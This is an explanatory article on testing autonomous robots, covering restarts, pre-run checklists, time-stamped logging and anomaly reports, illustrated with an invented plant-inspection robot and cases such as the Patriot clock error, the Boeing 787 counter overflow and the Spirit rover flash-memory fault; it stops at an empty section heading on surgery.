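# Reboot checklists and anomaly logging in the testing of autonomous robots

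## How an autonomous robot is tested

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person steering each movement. Planetary rovers, warehouse carts and hospital disinfection machines are examples. In the test phase, before a robot goes into ordinary use, its builders run it and compare its behavior with the specification, the written statement of what the robot must and must not do. Each item in the specification is called a requirement.

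Much of the work is routine. Testers restart the robot so that each run begins from a known state, go through a fixed list of checks, and keep a time-stamped log of the run. Afterwards they search the log for anomalies, meaning anything that differs from the specification or the testers' expectations, whether or not it turns out to be a fault. This routine supports oversight, which is people's ability to learn what a robot did and use that knowledge to stop or change it.

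### The parts and how they interact

A robot's software does roughly three kinds of work. Sensing programs use data from cameras, laser scanners and joint sensors to estimate where the robot is and what is around it. Planning programs use those estimates to choose a route or a sequence of actions, and control programs turn the plan into motor commands. Middleware, most commonly the Robot Operating System (ROS), carries messages between these programs.

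*Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes the second generation of the Robot Operating System. Each program is a "node", and nodes communicate in three ways. A topic is a named channel to which some nodes publish messages and others subscribe. For example, a laser scanner's node publishes its readings for the mapping node. A service is a request with a reply. An action suits a long job, such as walking to a pump, because the node that requested it receives progress reports and can cancel it. Topics matter most for testing because a developer can subscribe to one and see every message on it without changing the programs under test. A recorder that subscribes to many topics at once produces a log.

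Macenski and colleagues acknowledge that this design makes it harder to get the same execution twice, because nodes send messages asynchronously, each at its own pace.

It also allows faults to arise between components. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, examined 121 such faults from ten open-source projects. Eighty-three arose between programs, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment. The simplest kind is a mismatch of names. If the laser node publishes on the channel "laser_scan" while the mapping node listens on "scan", both programs run as written, but the mapping node receives nothing. Other faults depend on timing. In one navigation package, a routine freed the memory of an old map when a new map arrived. The program crashed because a laser message that arrived at the same moment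 triggered a second routine, which read the freed memory.

Two of Chen and colleagues' examples concern stopping. In one, a user pressed "cancel", the request crashed the control module, and the robot kept moving even after it had hit an obstacle. In the other, an unhandled error left the robot stuck at its last velocity command. Both are examples of unprogrammed behaviour, which no designer wrote or intended and which arises from interacting components, an unforeseen environment or a learned controller. The study cannot show how common such faults are among all robot faults, because Chen and colleagues collected only interaction bugs. Of the 86 bugs whose effects they could determine, 27 crashed the software and seven kept the robot from properly ending an action.

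An invented robot makes the problem easier to follow. Imagine a four-legged machine with 12 joints that walks round an industrial plant and inspects the equipment; call it the plant robot. Its specification has three requirements:

- After a stop command, the robot shall slow below 0.05 m/s within 0.5 s.
- The robot shall stay at least 0.5 m from people.
- The robot shall return to its dock before its battery falls under 20%.

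Suppose the plant robot walks at 0.8 m/s and brakes evenly, just fast enough to meet the stop requirement. Its average speed while braking is 0.425 m/s, so it covers about 0.21 m in half a second. If the program that detects people sends a stop command when a worker stands 0.6 m ahead, the robot comes to rest, or nearly so, about 0.39 m from the worker. This breaks the distance requirement even though the detector worked as designed and the legs braked in time, so testing either one alone would not reveal the failure. If the worker is walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, the worker covers another 0.7 m during braking, and the stop command would have to come at a distance of about 1.4 m.

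### One test cycle

A test of the plant robot has seven steps: restart, check, run, record, review, report and decide. Somebody has to write down what the test is before the first step. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature on testing robot software, divides a test case into four elements. The precondition is the state of the robot and its surroundings before the test. The test input is the command or stimulus. The expected outcome is what the robot should do, and the postcondition is the state the robot and its surroundings should be in after the test.

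A restart, or reboot, helps to establish the precondition. The tester stops the robot's computers and starts them again, which ends whatever the programs were doing but keeps persistent state such as saved maps and calibration values. This helps oversight by making runs easier to compare. If two runs start alike and end differently, the cause is less likely to be state left over from the day before, so the testers can look for it in the runs.

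The restart checklist comes next. It is a fixed list of checks that must pass before the run may begin, and it gives people grounds for believing that the run tested what they meant to test. For the plant robot, the checks might confirm that every joint is sending a signal, that the robot has the right map and that the stop button works. Spaceflight has formal versions of this step, called test readiness reviews, at which engineers establish that facilities, instruments and trained testers are ready. NASA describes them in the product verification chapter of its systems engineering handbook. In research on robots among the public, much of the equivalent knowledge has not been written down. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026), whose stated aim is to articulate this tacit knowledge, reports interviews with six experts about a draft list.

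During the run, the tester supplies the input, such as an order to walk to a pump and then, halfway there, a stop command. The run is the only step at which people can intervene to prevent harm. NASA tells its engineers to halt verification and write a report when they observe a "discrepancy", meaning any mismatch with the required or expected outcome.

The log covers the whole run and holds timestamped commands, events, sensor readings, internal states and outputs. To judge whether the robot met the stop requirement, a reviewer needs to know when the stop command arrived and the robot's speed from then on. If the log contains both, someone who was not at the plant can judge the run a month later.

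In the review, people compare the log with the expected outcome. If the stop command arrived at 41.20 s and the speed fell below 0.05 m/s at 41.63 s, the robot took 0.43 s and passed. If the speed had not fallen below that level until 41.85 s, the robot would have failed. Software can do part of this work. Runtime verification checks a single execution, live or from its log, against a formally written requirement, while an anomaly detector flags departures from a model of normal runs that it has learned or been given. The review is often harder than in the stop example, because it can be difficult to determine what the correct outcome would have been. Testers call this the "oracle problem". As Chur and colleagues point out, a robot can often solve a task correctly in several ways. If the plant robot meets a hose on the floor, it may step over it, walk round it or wait for someone to move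 it, and the specification may not define which is right.

A reviewer who finds an anomaly describes it in an anomaly report, which people then use to analyse the anomaly and close it with a decision. The report brings the anomaly to people with the authority to act on it. The fault may lie in the test rather than the robot, so NASA has engineers also check the events that led up to a discrepancy for errors in the procedure, if possible while the test set-up is still in place and the test can be repeated quickly and easily.

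The team then uses what it has learned to decide whether to repair the robot, correct the test, change the requirement or grant a waiver from it. A repair usually means repeating the tests, because the new software may have broken something that worked before. Regression tests are repeat runs that check for such damage.

### Verification and validation

The plant robot could meet all three requirements without inspecting anything. If it never left its dock, it would already be stopped whenever it was told to stop, its battery would stay full, and it would keep its distance from people as long as nobody came near the dock.

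Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes whether the robot meets its specification, from validation, which establishes whether it does what people need where they need it. In its chapter on validation, NASA bases verification on objective evidence that the product met every "shall" statement in the specification, and validation on the expectations of customers and users. Chur and colleagues make the same distinction between the two highest levels of testing. End-to-end tests run the complete robot to verify that it was built correctly. Acceptance tests put it into a realistic scenario to establish that it is the right robot, and require users or customers to confirm this.

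Some verification can be done without running the robot. NASA lists four methods: analysis, demonstration, inspection and test. An engineer could inspect the plant robot for a stop button, calculate whether one charge covers the longest route, and measure the stopping time in a test. A log is strong evidence where a requirement contains a number, as all three do here. For validation, the team also has to ask the people who run the plant whether the robot's inspections are any good.

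### Simulation and field tests

Most teams do some of their testing in simulation, with a virtual robot in a virtual plant. *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) reports a survey of 82 robotics developers, 85% of whom had used simulation for testing. Simulation is attractive because a virtual robot can fall down the stairs repeatedly without damage, and a computer can run the tests overnight.

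The virtual plant is only an approximation, though. Friction, materials that bend and sensor noise are hard to simulate, and they all matter to a legged robot on a wet steel floor. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey of the field, many projects have overcome it in walking, navigation and handling objects, for instance by randomly varying the simulated conditions during training. The survey still lists closing the gap among the most pressing challenges in robotics. Passing in simulation is therefore a reason to start testing the real robot, but only weak evidence of how it will behave.

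Field tests take place in the robot's intended surroundings or use data collected there. They are slow and expensive, and conditions are never quite the same from one run to the next. Chur and colleagues also count as field tests those in which developers replay field recordings in the laboratory, so logs can also serve as test material. Practitioners had long relied on real-world trials when *Robotics Software Engineering* (2020) gathered their views on service robots. They named such trials among their most common activities but saw robustness and validation as their top challenges.

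### The published research and one company's practice

In the widest recent review of the research, Chur and colleagues mapped 247 papers to the ISO standards for software testing. Of these, 43 covered simulation-based testing, 41 field-based techniques and 13 real-world testing. Only three dealt with unit tests, which check a small piece of code on its own, and seven with integration tests, which check pieces in combination. Five dealt with test activities, the planning, execution and evaluation that make up most of the cycle described above.

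They mainly criticize researchers for testing whole robots late. When a complete robot fails, the cause may lie in any component or any connection between two components, and finding it takes time. They also judge that robot testing is often ad hoc and depends on the developers' experience. Surprisingly, they found no robotics paper on boundary value analysis, which tests just inside and just outside a limit, even though it suits limits like the plant robot's 0.05 m/s, 0.5 m and 20%.

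These counts cover only published research, so they may understate routine work such as unit testing, which an engineer may do every day without anyone considering it worth a paper. The sorting was also a matter of judgement. Pairs of reviewers who independently screened 60 titles agreed on half of them.

The evidence on actual practice is narrower but much more detailed. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field* (2022), Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger studied tests of a disinfection robot from the small company Kelo, carried out from June 2020 to April 2021. The robot's ultraviolet lamps can harm people, so it switches them off when its cameras detect someone. The researchers interviewed three developers and examined the files from the tests.

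Kelo's engineers tested in two ways. Two or three times a week they held exploratory sessions, in which a developer tried to break the robot without following a formal plan. Once a feature was stable, they ran endurance tests full-time for a week, with written procedures and long periods of continuous operation. The exploratory sessions turned up corner cases that the risk analysis could have missed, and the engineers added the relevant ones to the endurance tests. They also improvised in response to what the robot had just done, so the test records contained more variations than the written procedures.

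The company had built a tool to link requirements, risks, bugs and test runs, but used it only occasionally because the small team did not have time to enter everything by hand. Ortega and colleagues analysed 37 test reports covering 238 runs. Only six of the reports named their log files, and those files matched 117 runs. For the others, developers had to match logs to reports by date and start time, which the researchers found laborious and error-prone. There were only 16 formal incident reports in ten months, and they were overwhelmingly about hardware. Software failures appeared mostly as remarks in the ordinary test reports.

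This example covers one robot at one company, and the campaign ended more than five years ago, so it cannot represent the industry. It does show that a team can record a lot of data and still struggle to match a recording to its test. Kelo's engineers also logged only the topics relevant to each test case, so the file would not have captured an anomaly on any other topic.

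## What a restart clears and what survives it

Restarting a robot's computer clears its working memory, or RAM, but leaves its files intact. RAM holds the running programs, their latest estimates and any queued tasks, and it loses its contents when the power goes off. Files are stored on a disk or in flash memory, which keeps data without power. They include maps, calibration values, settings and learned weights, which are the numbers that training has set in a neural network.

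### Three kinds of restart

In a software restart, the programs stop and start again while the electronics stay powered. In a full power cycle, someone switches the whole robot off and on. An automatic reset happens without human action, usually through a watchdog, a timer that a working program keeps setting back to its starting value. If a task misses its deadline, for example because the program hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the computer.

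Suppose the plant robot is walking to a pump, with visits to two valves still in its queue, when one of these restarts happens.

| What the plant robot holds | Software restart | Full power cycle | Watchdog reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position estimate, route and queued visits, in working memory | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Last command, held on the separate boards that drive the motors | May remain | Lost | May remain, unless the reset covers those boards |
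| Settings, maps, calibration values and learned weights, in files | Kept | Kept | Kept |

An abrupt restart can damage a file if a program is writing to it at that moment. A legged robot may also fall over if its motors lose power during the restart. A restart doesn't change the robot's surroundings or recharge its battery.

A command left on a motor board can keep a robot moving. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes two trash barrels on wheels that hidden researchers steered round plazas in New York. In early tests, a robot could roll out of radio range just before a stop command and keep going, because its motor board went on executing the last command it had received. Restarting the main computer would not necessarily have cleared that command. The researchers put a watchdog on the motor board itself. After one second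 without a signal, it shut down the motors but did not restart the computer.

Learned weights are stored in a file, so they survive a restart. If training has left the plant robot's walking network with a tendency to slip on wet steel, the robot will still have that tendency after a restart. Some controllers also adjust their weights as they run. A restart discards those adjustments unless a program has saved them, so the robot may walk differently afterwards even though nobody has changed its software.

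### Why testers restart, and what they can lose

Restarting makes runs easier to compare, and it is also a quick repair. Bu and colleagues advise that "restarting is always your best friend" for software problems in the field, although their robots had human drivers and much simpler software than autonomous robots have.

A restart alone does not make two runs comparable, because the robot's saved files have to match too. Say the plant robot detects a hose on Monday and saves it in its map as an obstacle. A worker removes the hose overnight. On Tuesday the testers restart the robot and send it to the same pump, and it takes a detour around where the hose was. To start both runs from the same state, the testers would also have to restore the map from before Monday's run.

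A restart can also destroy evidence. If the plant robot freezes on a staircase, its working memory may show which program was waiting for which. Restarting gets the robot moving again but erases that information, so the testers may never learn the cause. If the computer still responds, they can copy the memory to a file before restarting. Otherwise they have only what the log already recorded.

### Faults that need a long run

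Some faults grow with running time, and a team that restarts its robot every morning may never see them.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the auditors of the US Congress, the cause was a timing error that grew while the system stayed on.

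The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from start-up, and the computer converted the count into seconds. A tenth has no exact binary form, just as a third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could store only 24 binary digits, so each tick lost about 0.000000095 s. The error reached 0.0034 s after an hour (36,000 ticks) and 0.3433 s after 100 hours.

The system used the time to predict where a detected missile would appear next, and the radar then looked only in that area, the "range gate". The GAO calculated how far the error moved the range gate:

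| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target lay outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

A reboot took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, which removed the error. The Patriot's designers had expected it to move often and to operate for only a few hours in one place, which would have kept the error small. Israeli users reported a 20% shift after eight hours, and the Army received their data two weeks before the attack. Army officials corrected the software but assumed that other users did not run their systems for so long. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without specifying a length. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February,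 the day after the attack.

Boeing found a similar fault in the 787 during laboratory testing. The resulting directive from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mentions no flight on which the fault had cut the power (Federal Register, 2015). A software counter in each generator control unit overflowed after 248 days of continuous power and put the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had been started together, they would all enter this mode at the same time, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, even in flight. The directive does not explain how the counter works, but 248 days fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which reaches its limit of 2³¹ after 248.55 days.

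The FAA ordered operators to switch off the aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days and called this an interim measure. Its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the shutdowns with a requirement to install new software.

Regular restarts made sense for the 787 because Boeing knew what the fault was and when it would occur. Testers don't yet know this about a robot's faults. If the plant robot's testers restart it every day and the plant then leaves it on for a month, its first run of more than 24 hours will take place among workers. Some test runs should last longer than the robot will ever run in service, without a restart. Kelo's week-long endurance tests of its disinfection robot are a partial example, though a week would not have exposed the 787's counter. For a fault that slow, engineers have to read the code or start the counter close to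 its limit.

### The Spirit rover, January 2004

Restarting the Mars rover Spirit should have cured a fault but instead reproduced it dozens of times. Spirit was one of two rovers that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) landed on Mars in January 2004. *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, by Reeves and Neilson, two engineers who worked on the rover, is the fullest account of the fault.

Spirit stored its data as files in flash memory. Its file-system software, part of a commercial operating system, kept an index of those files in working memory and rebuilt the index from flash at every start. Because of a design flaw, the software only marked a deleted file's entry as deleted and kept reserving working memory for it. The memory needed therefore depended on the largest number of files each directory had ever held, and Spirit had been accumulating files since its launch seven months earlier.

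Two wrong settings made this dangerous. One let the index take up all the free working memory. With the other, when a program asked for memory and none was left, the system suspended the program without warning instead of rejecting the request, as it should have.

On 21 January, Spirit's 18th Martian day, or "sol", a batch of new files used up the memory, and the system suspended the program that was writing them. The rover's health monitor, which did much the same job as a watchdog, checked for suspended programs, found this one, and reset the computer.

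The reset emptied working memory, but on startup the software rebuilt the same oversized index from the directories in flash. The next time a program tried to create a file, it ran out of memory, the system suspended it, and the health monitor forced another reset. Rayl (2004), in *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*, quotes Reeves as saying that a reset can completely clear up such a problem "in many cases", but did not here.

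When an error recurred during start-up, the software paused before resetting again. The pauses lasted 15 minutes, 15 minutes and an hour, and then the pattern repeated. The designers meant them to give people on Earth time to step in. Reports of the number of resets differ, partly because they date from different days. JPL's *Rover Team Readies for Second Landing While Trying to Mend Spirit*, issued on 23 January, reported more than 60 in three days. Three days later, Rayl (2004), in *Spirit is "In Recovery"*, reported more than 125, while the Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit but Not Enough Memory* reported more than 130.

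The suspended program also held a software lock on the file system. The shutdown routine waited indefinitely for that lock, so Spirit could not switch itself off at night and ran down its batteries. Early on sol 21, a protective circuit disconnected the batteries, and the electronics had no power until sunrise. This was in effect a full power cycle, but it did not fix the fault either, because the files were still in flash.

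The resets did help the engineers diagnose the fault. Spirit alternated between stored copies of its flight software at each restart and failed with all of them, so a corrupted program was unlikely. It was also sending live data but no recorded data. Recorded data came from flash memory, so the engineers mainly suspected that memory and its file system.

On sol 21 the team repeatedly sent Spirit a command for what they called "crippled mode". Hardware alone processed this command, so it worked even when the software was malfunctioning. The command set a marker, and when the software found it at start-up, it ignored flash memory and created an empty file system in working memory. With no old files to index, Spirit started normally and shut down on command. The marker survived a reset but not a loss of power, so the team had to send the command again every morning.

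In crippled mode, the engineers also could not readily read much of the diagnostic data, because it was in the flash memory that the rover was not using. They had to invent new ways to retrieve it. On sol 27 they deleted many obsolete files and directories, started Spirit in its normal mode and found that the resets had stopped.

The many resets and failed attempts to use the files had corrupted some of the data, so the team decided to erase the flash memory completely. They first had Spirit transmit the most important data still in it, according to JPL's *Mars Rover Spirit Restored to Health*. On sol 32 they erased the memory in small pieces and checked after each one that both copies of the flight software were intact. They then rebuilt the file system, and Spirit returned to scientific work on sol 33.

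### How the fault got through testing

Some of the software developers had known that the index could grow. They had planned to measure its memory use during testing and then choose the final settings, but the project had only three years from concept to launch and they never finished this work. Reeves and Neilson argue that a formal list of unfinished items would have forced someone to resolve the issue. They also fault the project for not holding the commercial file-system software to the rule that barred JPL's own programs from taking extra memory after start-up.

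The test runs were shorter than the mission and involved fewer files. The mission manager told Rayl that the longest readiness test lasted ten days, and the fault occurred on sol 18. Reeves and Neilson doubt that anything except a longer test would have exposed it, and say that the schedule did not allow one.

A reviewer might have found the problem without a longer test by plotting free memory against time. When engineers went back to the data from one of the readiness tests, they could see free memory shrinking. The rover's software had reported the figures, but at low priority and in a format the usual analysis tools did not read, and nobody had looked at them.

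JPL then changed how it ran both rovers. Controllers would stop all activities if free memory fell to 800 kilobytes, and they would delete files within 24 hours of receiving them on Earth instead of 48 hours. New software in April 2004 removed the entries for deleted files before building the index. It also put a rover into crippled mode automatically after several resets and limited how long the shutdown routine would wait for the file system.

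The engineers did not make the most direct repair, which was to set a fixed limit on the index's memory. The limit would have been easy to set, but they did not know how the software would behave when it reached that limit, and finding out would have taken a long series of tests.

NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) turned the case into seven recommendations, including automated analysis of test data and regular reports on the computer's resources.

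Erasing the files fixed Spirit because the problem was in the files, but erasing files does not repair worn-out hardware. Ten years later, the twin rover, Opportunity, kept resetting and losing data after controllers had reformatted its flash memory (Nowakowski, 2014, *Opportunity rover struggles with flash memory problems*). They ran it without flash while they prepared to mask off a faulty part of the memory.

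### Behavior that a restart sets off

Spirit's resets also changed its behavior in a way that misled the engineers diagnosing it. An unexpected reset erased the rover's record of where its main antenna was pointing. At the next scheduled transmission the software could not aim the antenna, so it declared a radio fault, cancelled the transmission and switched to a much slower rate for receiving commands. The engineers knew that a reset alone did not change that rate, so at first they could not explain the slowdown. Reeves and Neilson trace it to the missing antenna position, which only a calibration ordered from Earth could restore.

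Restarts had caused surprises in testing at JPL too. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004), a study of anomaly reports from JPL spacecraft, gives two examples.

One tester sent commands to a hardware unit that was switched off and expected it to reject them. Instead, the unit executed them when it was rebooted. The specification required this behavior and the rest of the system needed it, so there was no fault to repair. It was still an anomaly because the tester had expected something else, and Lutz and Mikulski warn that the same misunderstanding could cause a serious problem in flight.

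In another case, analysis of a test anomaly showed that during a reboot the software had to re-enable a reset driver, a component involved in resetting hardware. This requirement was missing from the specification, so comparing the software with the specification would not have revealed the problem. The project added this step to the flight software.

The plant robot's testers could look for both kinds of surprise by testing the restart itself. With the robot on a safety harness, they could switch off the leg controllers, send an order to walk, and switch the controllers on again. If the robot starts walking, they know that old orders can survive a restart. They could then restart the robot while it is walking and send a stop command as soon as it has restarted, to check whether the stop function still works.

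## The checklist between restart and test run

A usable item on the restart checklist includes the requirement it protects, a measurement, an acceptance limit, and what happens if the result falls outside that limit. "Check the radio" includes none of these, so two testers could do different things and both tick the box.

### From a requirement to a check

The plant robot has to slow below 0.05 m/s within 0.5 s of a stop command. To turn this requirement into checks, its testers ask what must work for the robot to meet it, and what must work for anyone to prove that it did. The list needs an item on the radio link because the command has to reach the robot, one on the joints because the legs have to brake, and one on the clocks because a reviewer will later calculate the stopping time from two time stamps.

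When the tester's handheld console timestamps the stop command and the robot timestamps its own speed, any difference between their clocks distorts the measured stopping time. If the console's clock runs 0.1 s ahead, the 0.43 s stop in the earlier example really took 0.53 s, and the log shows a pass for a robot that failed. Limiting the clock difference to 0.01 s keeps the error within 0.01 s, so the reviewer can treat any result between 0.49 s and 0.51 s as undecided.

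Writing the checks can also expose a gap in the specification. The requirement leaves open whether the half second starts when the tester presses the button or when the robot receives the command. If it starts with the button, a radio delay of 0.1 s leaves only 0.4 s for braking, and a robot walking at 0.8 m/s has to brake at about 1.9 m/s² instead of 1.5 m/s². Someone has to decide this before the radio item can have a limit. In the list below, the half second starts with the button, and the radio delay may take up to 0.05 s of it. The robot and the figures are invented.

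| Check | Requirement it protects | Measurement and limit | Who does it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | All three | Checksum of the installed files matches the release under test | Robot | Block |
| Settings | All three | Speed, distance and docking limits match the approved file | Robot | Block |
| Calibration | Distance | Laser scanner places a post 2 m ahead within 0.02 m of its true position | Person and robot | Block |
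| Sensors | Distance | Mapping program receives at least nine laser scans a second | Robot | Block |
| Joints | Stop | Each of the 12 joints moves 5° on command, to within 0.5° | Robot, with a person watching | Block |
| Radio link | Stop | None of 1,000 test messages takes longer than 0.05 s | Robot | Block |
| Emergency stop | Stop | Button cuts the power to every motor within 0.2 s, with the robot in a harness | Person | Block |
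| Clock | Stop | Robot and console differ by at most 0.01 s | Robot | Block |
| Free log storage | All three | At least 108 GB | Robot | Warn; block below 72 GB |
| Battery | Docking | At least 65% charge | Robot | Warn; shorten the route |

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file changes. The checklist includes the software, settings and calibration items because all three survive a restart and may be left over from somebody else's test.

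The storage limits assume that the robot records 20 megabytes a second, which fills 72 GB in an hour-long run. The warning level is 50% higher. The full route uses 35% of a full battery charge, 20% must remain when the robot reaches the dock, and the testers want another 10% as a margin.

Even if none of the 1,000 messages in the radio check is late, the true share of late messages could still be about 0.3%. The result also applies only to the place where the robot stood, and the radio link may be much worse at the far end of a steel plant. A tester could walk the route with the radio once a week and keep the quick check for each restart.

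### Blocking a run or only warning

A checklist item should block the run if its failure could hurt someone or make the results worthless. A dead emergency stop could lead to an injury, and the wrong software version would make the results worthless because the testers would be testing a program they did not mean to test. A half-full battery need not block the run as long as the testers choose a shorter route.

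The same measurement can have a separate limit for each purpose, as in the storage item. With 90 GB free, the disk can hold this run but may not have room for the next. With 60 GB free, the disk would fill up before the run ended, and the testers would lose the last ten minutes of the recording.

Testers under time pressure will look for ways round the checklist if trivial items block the run, and they will stop reading warnings if there are too many. The log should therefore record each warning and the name of the person who decided to carry on, so that a reviewer who later finds an anomaly can see, for example, that the battery was low at the start.

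### Self-tests and checks by a person

A robot can run a self-test in seconds and the same way every time. It can also run one after an unplanned restart, such as an overnight watchdog reset.

A self-test is limited because the robot measures itself with the parts under test. Suppose a knock has turned the plant robot's laser scanner by 3°. The scanner still delivers its scans on time, so it passes the sensor item, but it places a worker 2 m away about 10 cm to one side of their true position. The calibration item catches this because it checks the scanner against a post that a person has put at a known spot. The plant robot also counts scans at the receiving end, because a check at the laser's end would have passed despite the mismatched channel names that Chen and colleagues describe.

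People are also better at noticing damage that no sensor covers. The *Hardware Checklist (Pre-Competition)* from Bit-Bots, a RoboCup robot football team, has 12 items for when the robot is switched off. Someone looks for damaged cable insulation and cracks in the 3D-printed parts, turns the motors by hand to feel for stiffness, and replaces missing screws, including those hidden under the springs. Just before power-on, one more item requires the arms and legs to be in the right starting position.

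Another nine items come after power-on. The motors first run without torque, so a person can move the limbs freely and check that the on-screen model follows. The person then touches the robot's hands to its legs. If the hands on the screen miss the legs, a joint is reporting the wrong angle, an error that can't be detected from the robot's joint readings alone. After that, the robot takes up a fixed pose, walks under remote control and gets up from the ground. A serious fault therefore has a good chance of appearing before the robot is moving under its own power.

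The list has only one numerical limit, a camera rate of 10 Hz. The same item also includes "low jitter", meaning that pictures should arrive at even intervals, but without a number. The list does not specify which failures should keep a robot off the field. An experienced team can probably judge this without written criteria, but a new member would have to ask.

*A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes software for humanoids that open doors and carry objects. The dissertation's user guide sorts the prerequisites into five groups: the robot and its controller, its motion and reach, perception and remote operation, hands, and computers. Users build their first simple behavior in simulation. In the guide's example on a real robot, the robot repeatedly opens a door. Users start the system, get the robot standing, set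 up the operator's screen and the hand, and move the arm into a ready position before having the robot turn the handle. The complete task comes last, as on the Bit-Bots list.

### Starting from what the robot does

Engineers who inherit a robot with little documentation may have no good specification from which to derive a checklist. *Establishing Reliable Robot Behavior using Capability Analysis Tables* (Edwards, McGuire and Redfield, 2020) proposes rebuilding the missing knowledge with a capability analysis table, which links each of the robot's behaviors to the conditions it needs.

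An engineer builds the table in six steps. The first is to name the core behaviors, the things the robot should do reliably. The engineer then lists the inputs as columns and the expected outputs as rows, and fills in the condition that each input must meet. The fifth step adds what has to happen for the robot to switch into each behavior, and the last adds notes. For an early Roomba vacuum cleaner, the result looks like this, with a dash wherever a behavior does not need an input:

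| Behavior and expected output | Battery level | Warning light | Type of cleaning | Velocity | Previous behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive: wheels move | Has a value | Not active | – | Available | Charging |
| Clean: picks up dirt | Has a value | Not active | Available | – | Charging |
| Charging: power level rises | Has a value | – | – | None | Clean |

All the conditions in a table row must hold at once. For example, the wheels should move if the battery reports a level, the warning light is off, a velocity is available and the robot has just been charging. If an output can occur in several ways, each has its own sub-row, and meeting any one of them is enough. Engineers can also break a behavior down in a more detailed table. In the driving table, the Roomba rolls forward only if its bump sensor detects no obstacle and its cliff sensor detects no drop.

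Edwards and colleagues also set three baseline tests. The Roomba should gain charge without moving when charging, drive without a warning light, and vacuum without a warning light. A team could repeat such tests after every restart. If every condition in a row of the table holds and the wheels still do not turn, either a part has failed or the table is missing a condition.

The plant robot's testers could use a table like this to fit the checklist to the day's test. If the robot will only walk to a pump and back, they can read the row for walking and leave the gas sensor off the checklist. They would need stricter conditions than the Roomba's, because "has a value" is true even of a battery at 2%. Read strictly, the Roomba table also offers no way to get from Drive to Charging. That may be a deliberate simplification, but it is much easier to see in a table than in thousands of lines of code.

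### Items that come from experience

The Bit-Bots list includes hidden screws, presumably because somebody once lost one. Nobody would think of that item from reading a specification or a table of behaviors. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* gathers this kind of knowledge from researchers who have put robots in museums, stations and city squares.

The researchers who wrote it had 42 years of such work between them. Each wrote down the steps they had taken in past projects, or wished they had taken, and the group merged the results. The merged list was too long to read, so they sorted it into a grid with three phases (before, during and after the deployment) and three subjects (the robot, the people and the public place), and then moved the details to the backs of 48 topic cards. The card on site visits, for example, lists going at the time of day planned for the deployment, trying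 the wireless connection in several spots and looking for gutters and stairs.

Most of the changes made after the interviews with the six experts were additions. One expert objected to the order of the cards, because choosing the robot came first and this expert always started with the site.

This is a planning aid with almost no measurements or limits, so it could not replace the plant robot's list. It might improve that list, because it covers matters that a specification tends to leave out, such as who is on hand when the robot stops working. One of its authors used the topics to plan a deployment in a university rotunda in 2025. Because of them, she wrote short guides for the robot's handlers on starting it and dealing with problems. A motor still overheated after several hours. More people had come than expected, so the robot moved more than it ever had in testing. The handlers had to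 let the motor cool before restarting the robot.

### CERBERUS's shakeout and version freeze

A check is valid only until somebody changes the robot. Team CERBERUS made this a rule while preparing for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by a US defense research agency. Robots had an hour to search tunnels, urban structures and caves for objects such as backpacks and mannequins, and only one person on each team could direct them. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team prepared its four-legged and flying robots.

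Every week, usually on a Friday, the team held a "shakeout" with some of its robots. In the laboratory, members first tested basic functions such as planning a route, building a map and reporting objects. They then took the robots to a university basement or a garage for a practice mission of about 20 minutes. The team introduced this routine after the first round of the competition, in August 2019.

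Field tests in mines and bunkers used a stricter version. About a week before a test, the team agreed on which new features to try. The day before, every robot had to pass the shakeout individually. If one malfunctioned, the team either repaired the software or went back to an earlier version that had passed. All the robots then had to switch to the same version and repeat the shakeout. Once a robot passed, it was "mission-ready" and nobody was allowed to update its software or hardware.

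Without the freeze, a programmer could change the route planner at midnight and the robot would arrive at the mine with untested software. The team retests all the robots because a repair for one may not suit another. Because of the freeze, the team sometimes goes into the field with a fault it knows how to fix. On the afternoon before the final in September 2021, the members had changes ready that could have improved their planning and mapping software, but they left them out after a long discussion. Tranzatto and colleagues consider this kind of caution crucial to the team's success.

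CERBERUS won, and its four walking robots got through the final without a fall. That is encouraging but does not prove much about the procedure. Another team, CSIRO Data61, matched its 23 points and lost only because it reported its last object later. CERBERUS also changed to a stronger model of robot and held dozens of field tests, so no one can separate the effect of the shakeouts from these other factors.

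The final also showed that a deliberately chosen setting can cause trouble. One kind of target was a room filled with carbon dioxide, which DARPA's specification put at 3,000 parts per million. The team set its detectors to 1,500 so the robots would notice a leak from farther away. Between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, one robot sent 30 gas reports. The supervisor had to work through them while directing the other robots, and he scored no points between the fifteenth and thirty-third minutes. Checking the settings against the specification would have flagged the number, but the team would probably have approved it anyway. A practice mission with a source of gas might have done more to persuade them to change it.

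### The evidence from surgery

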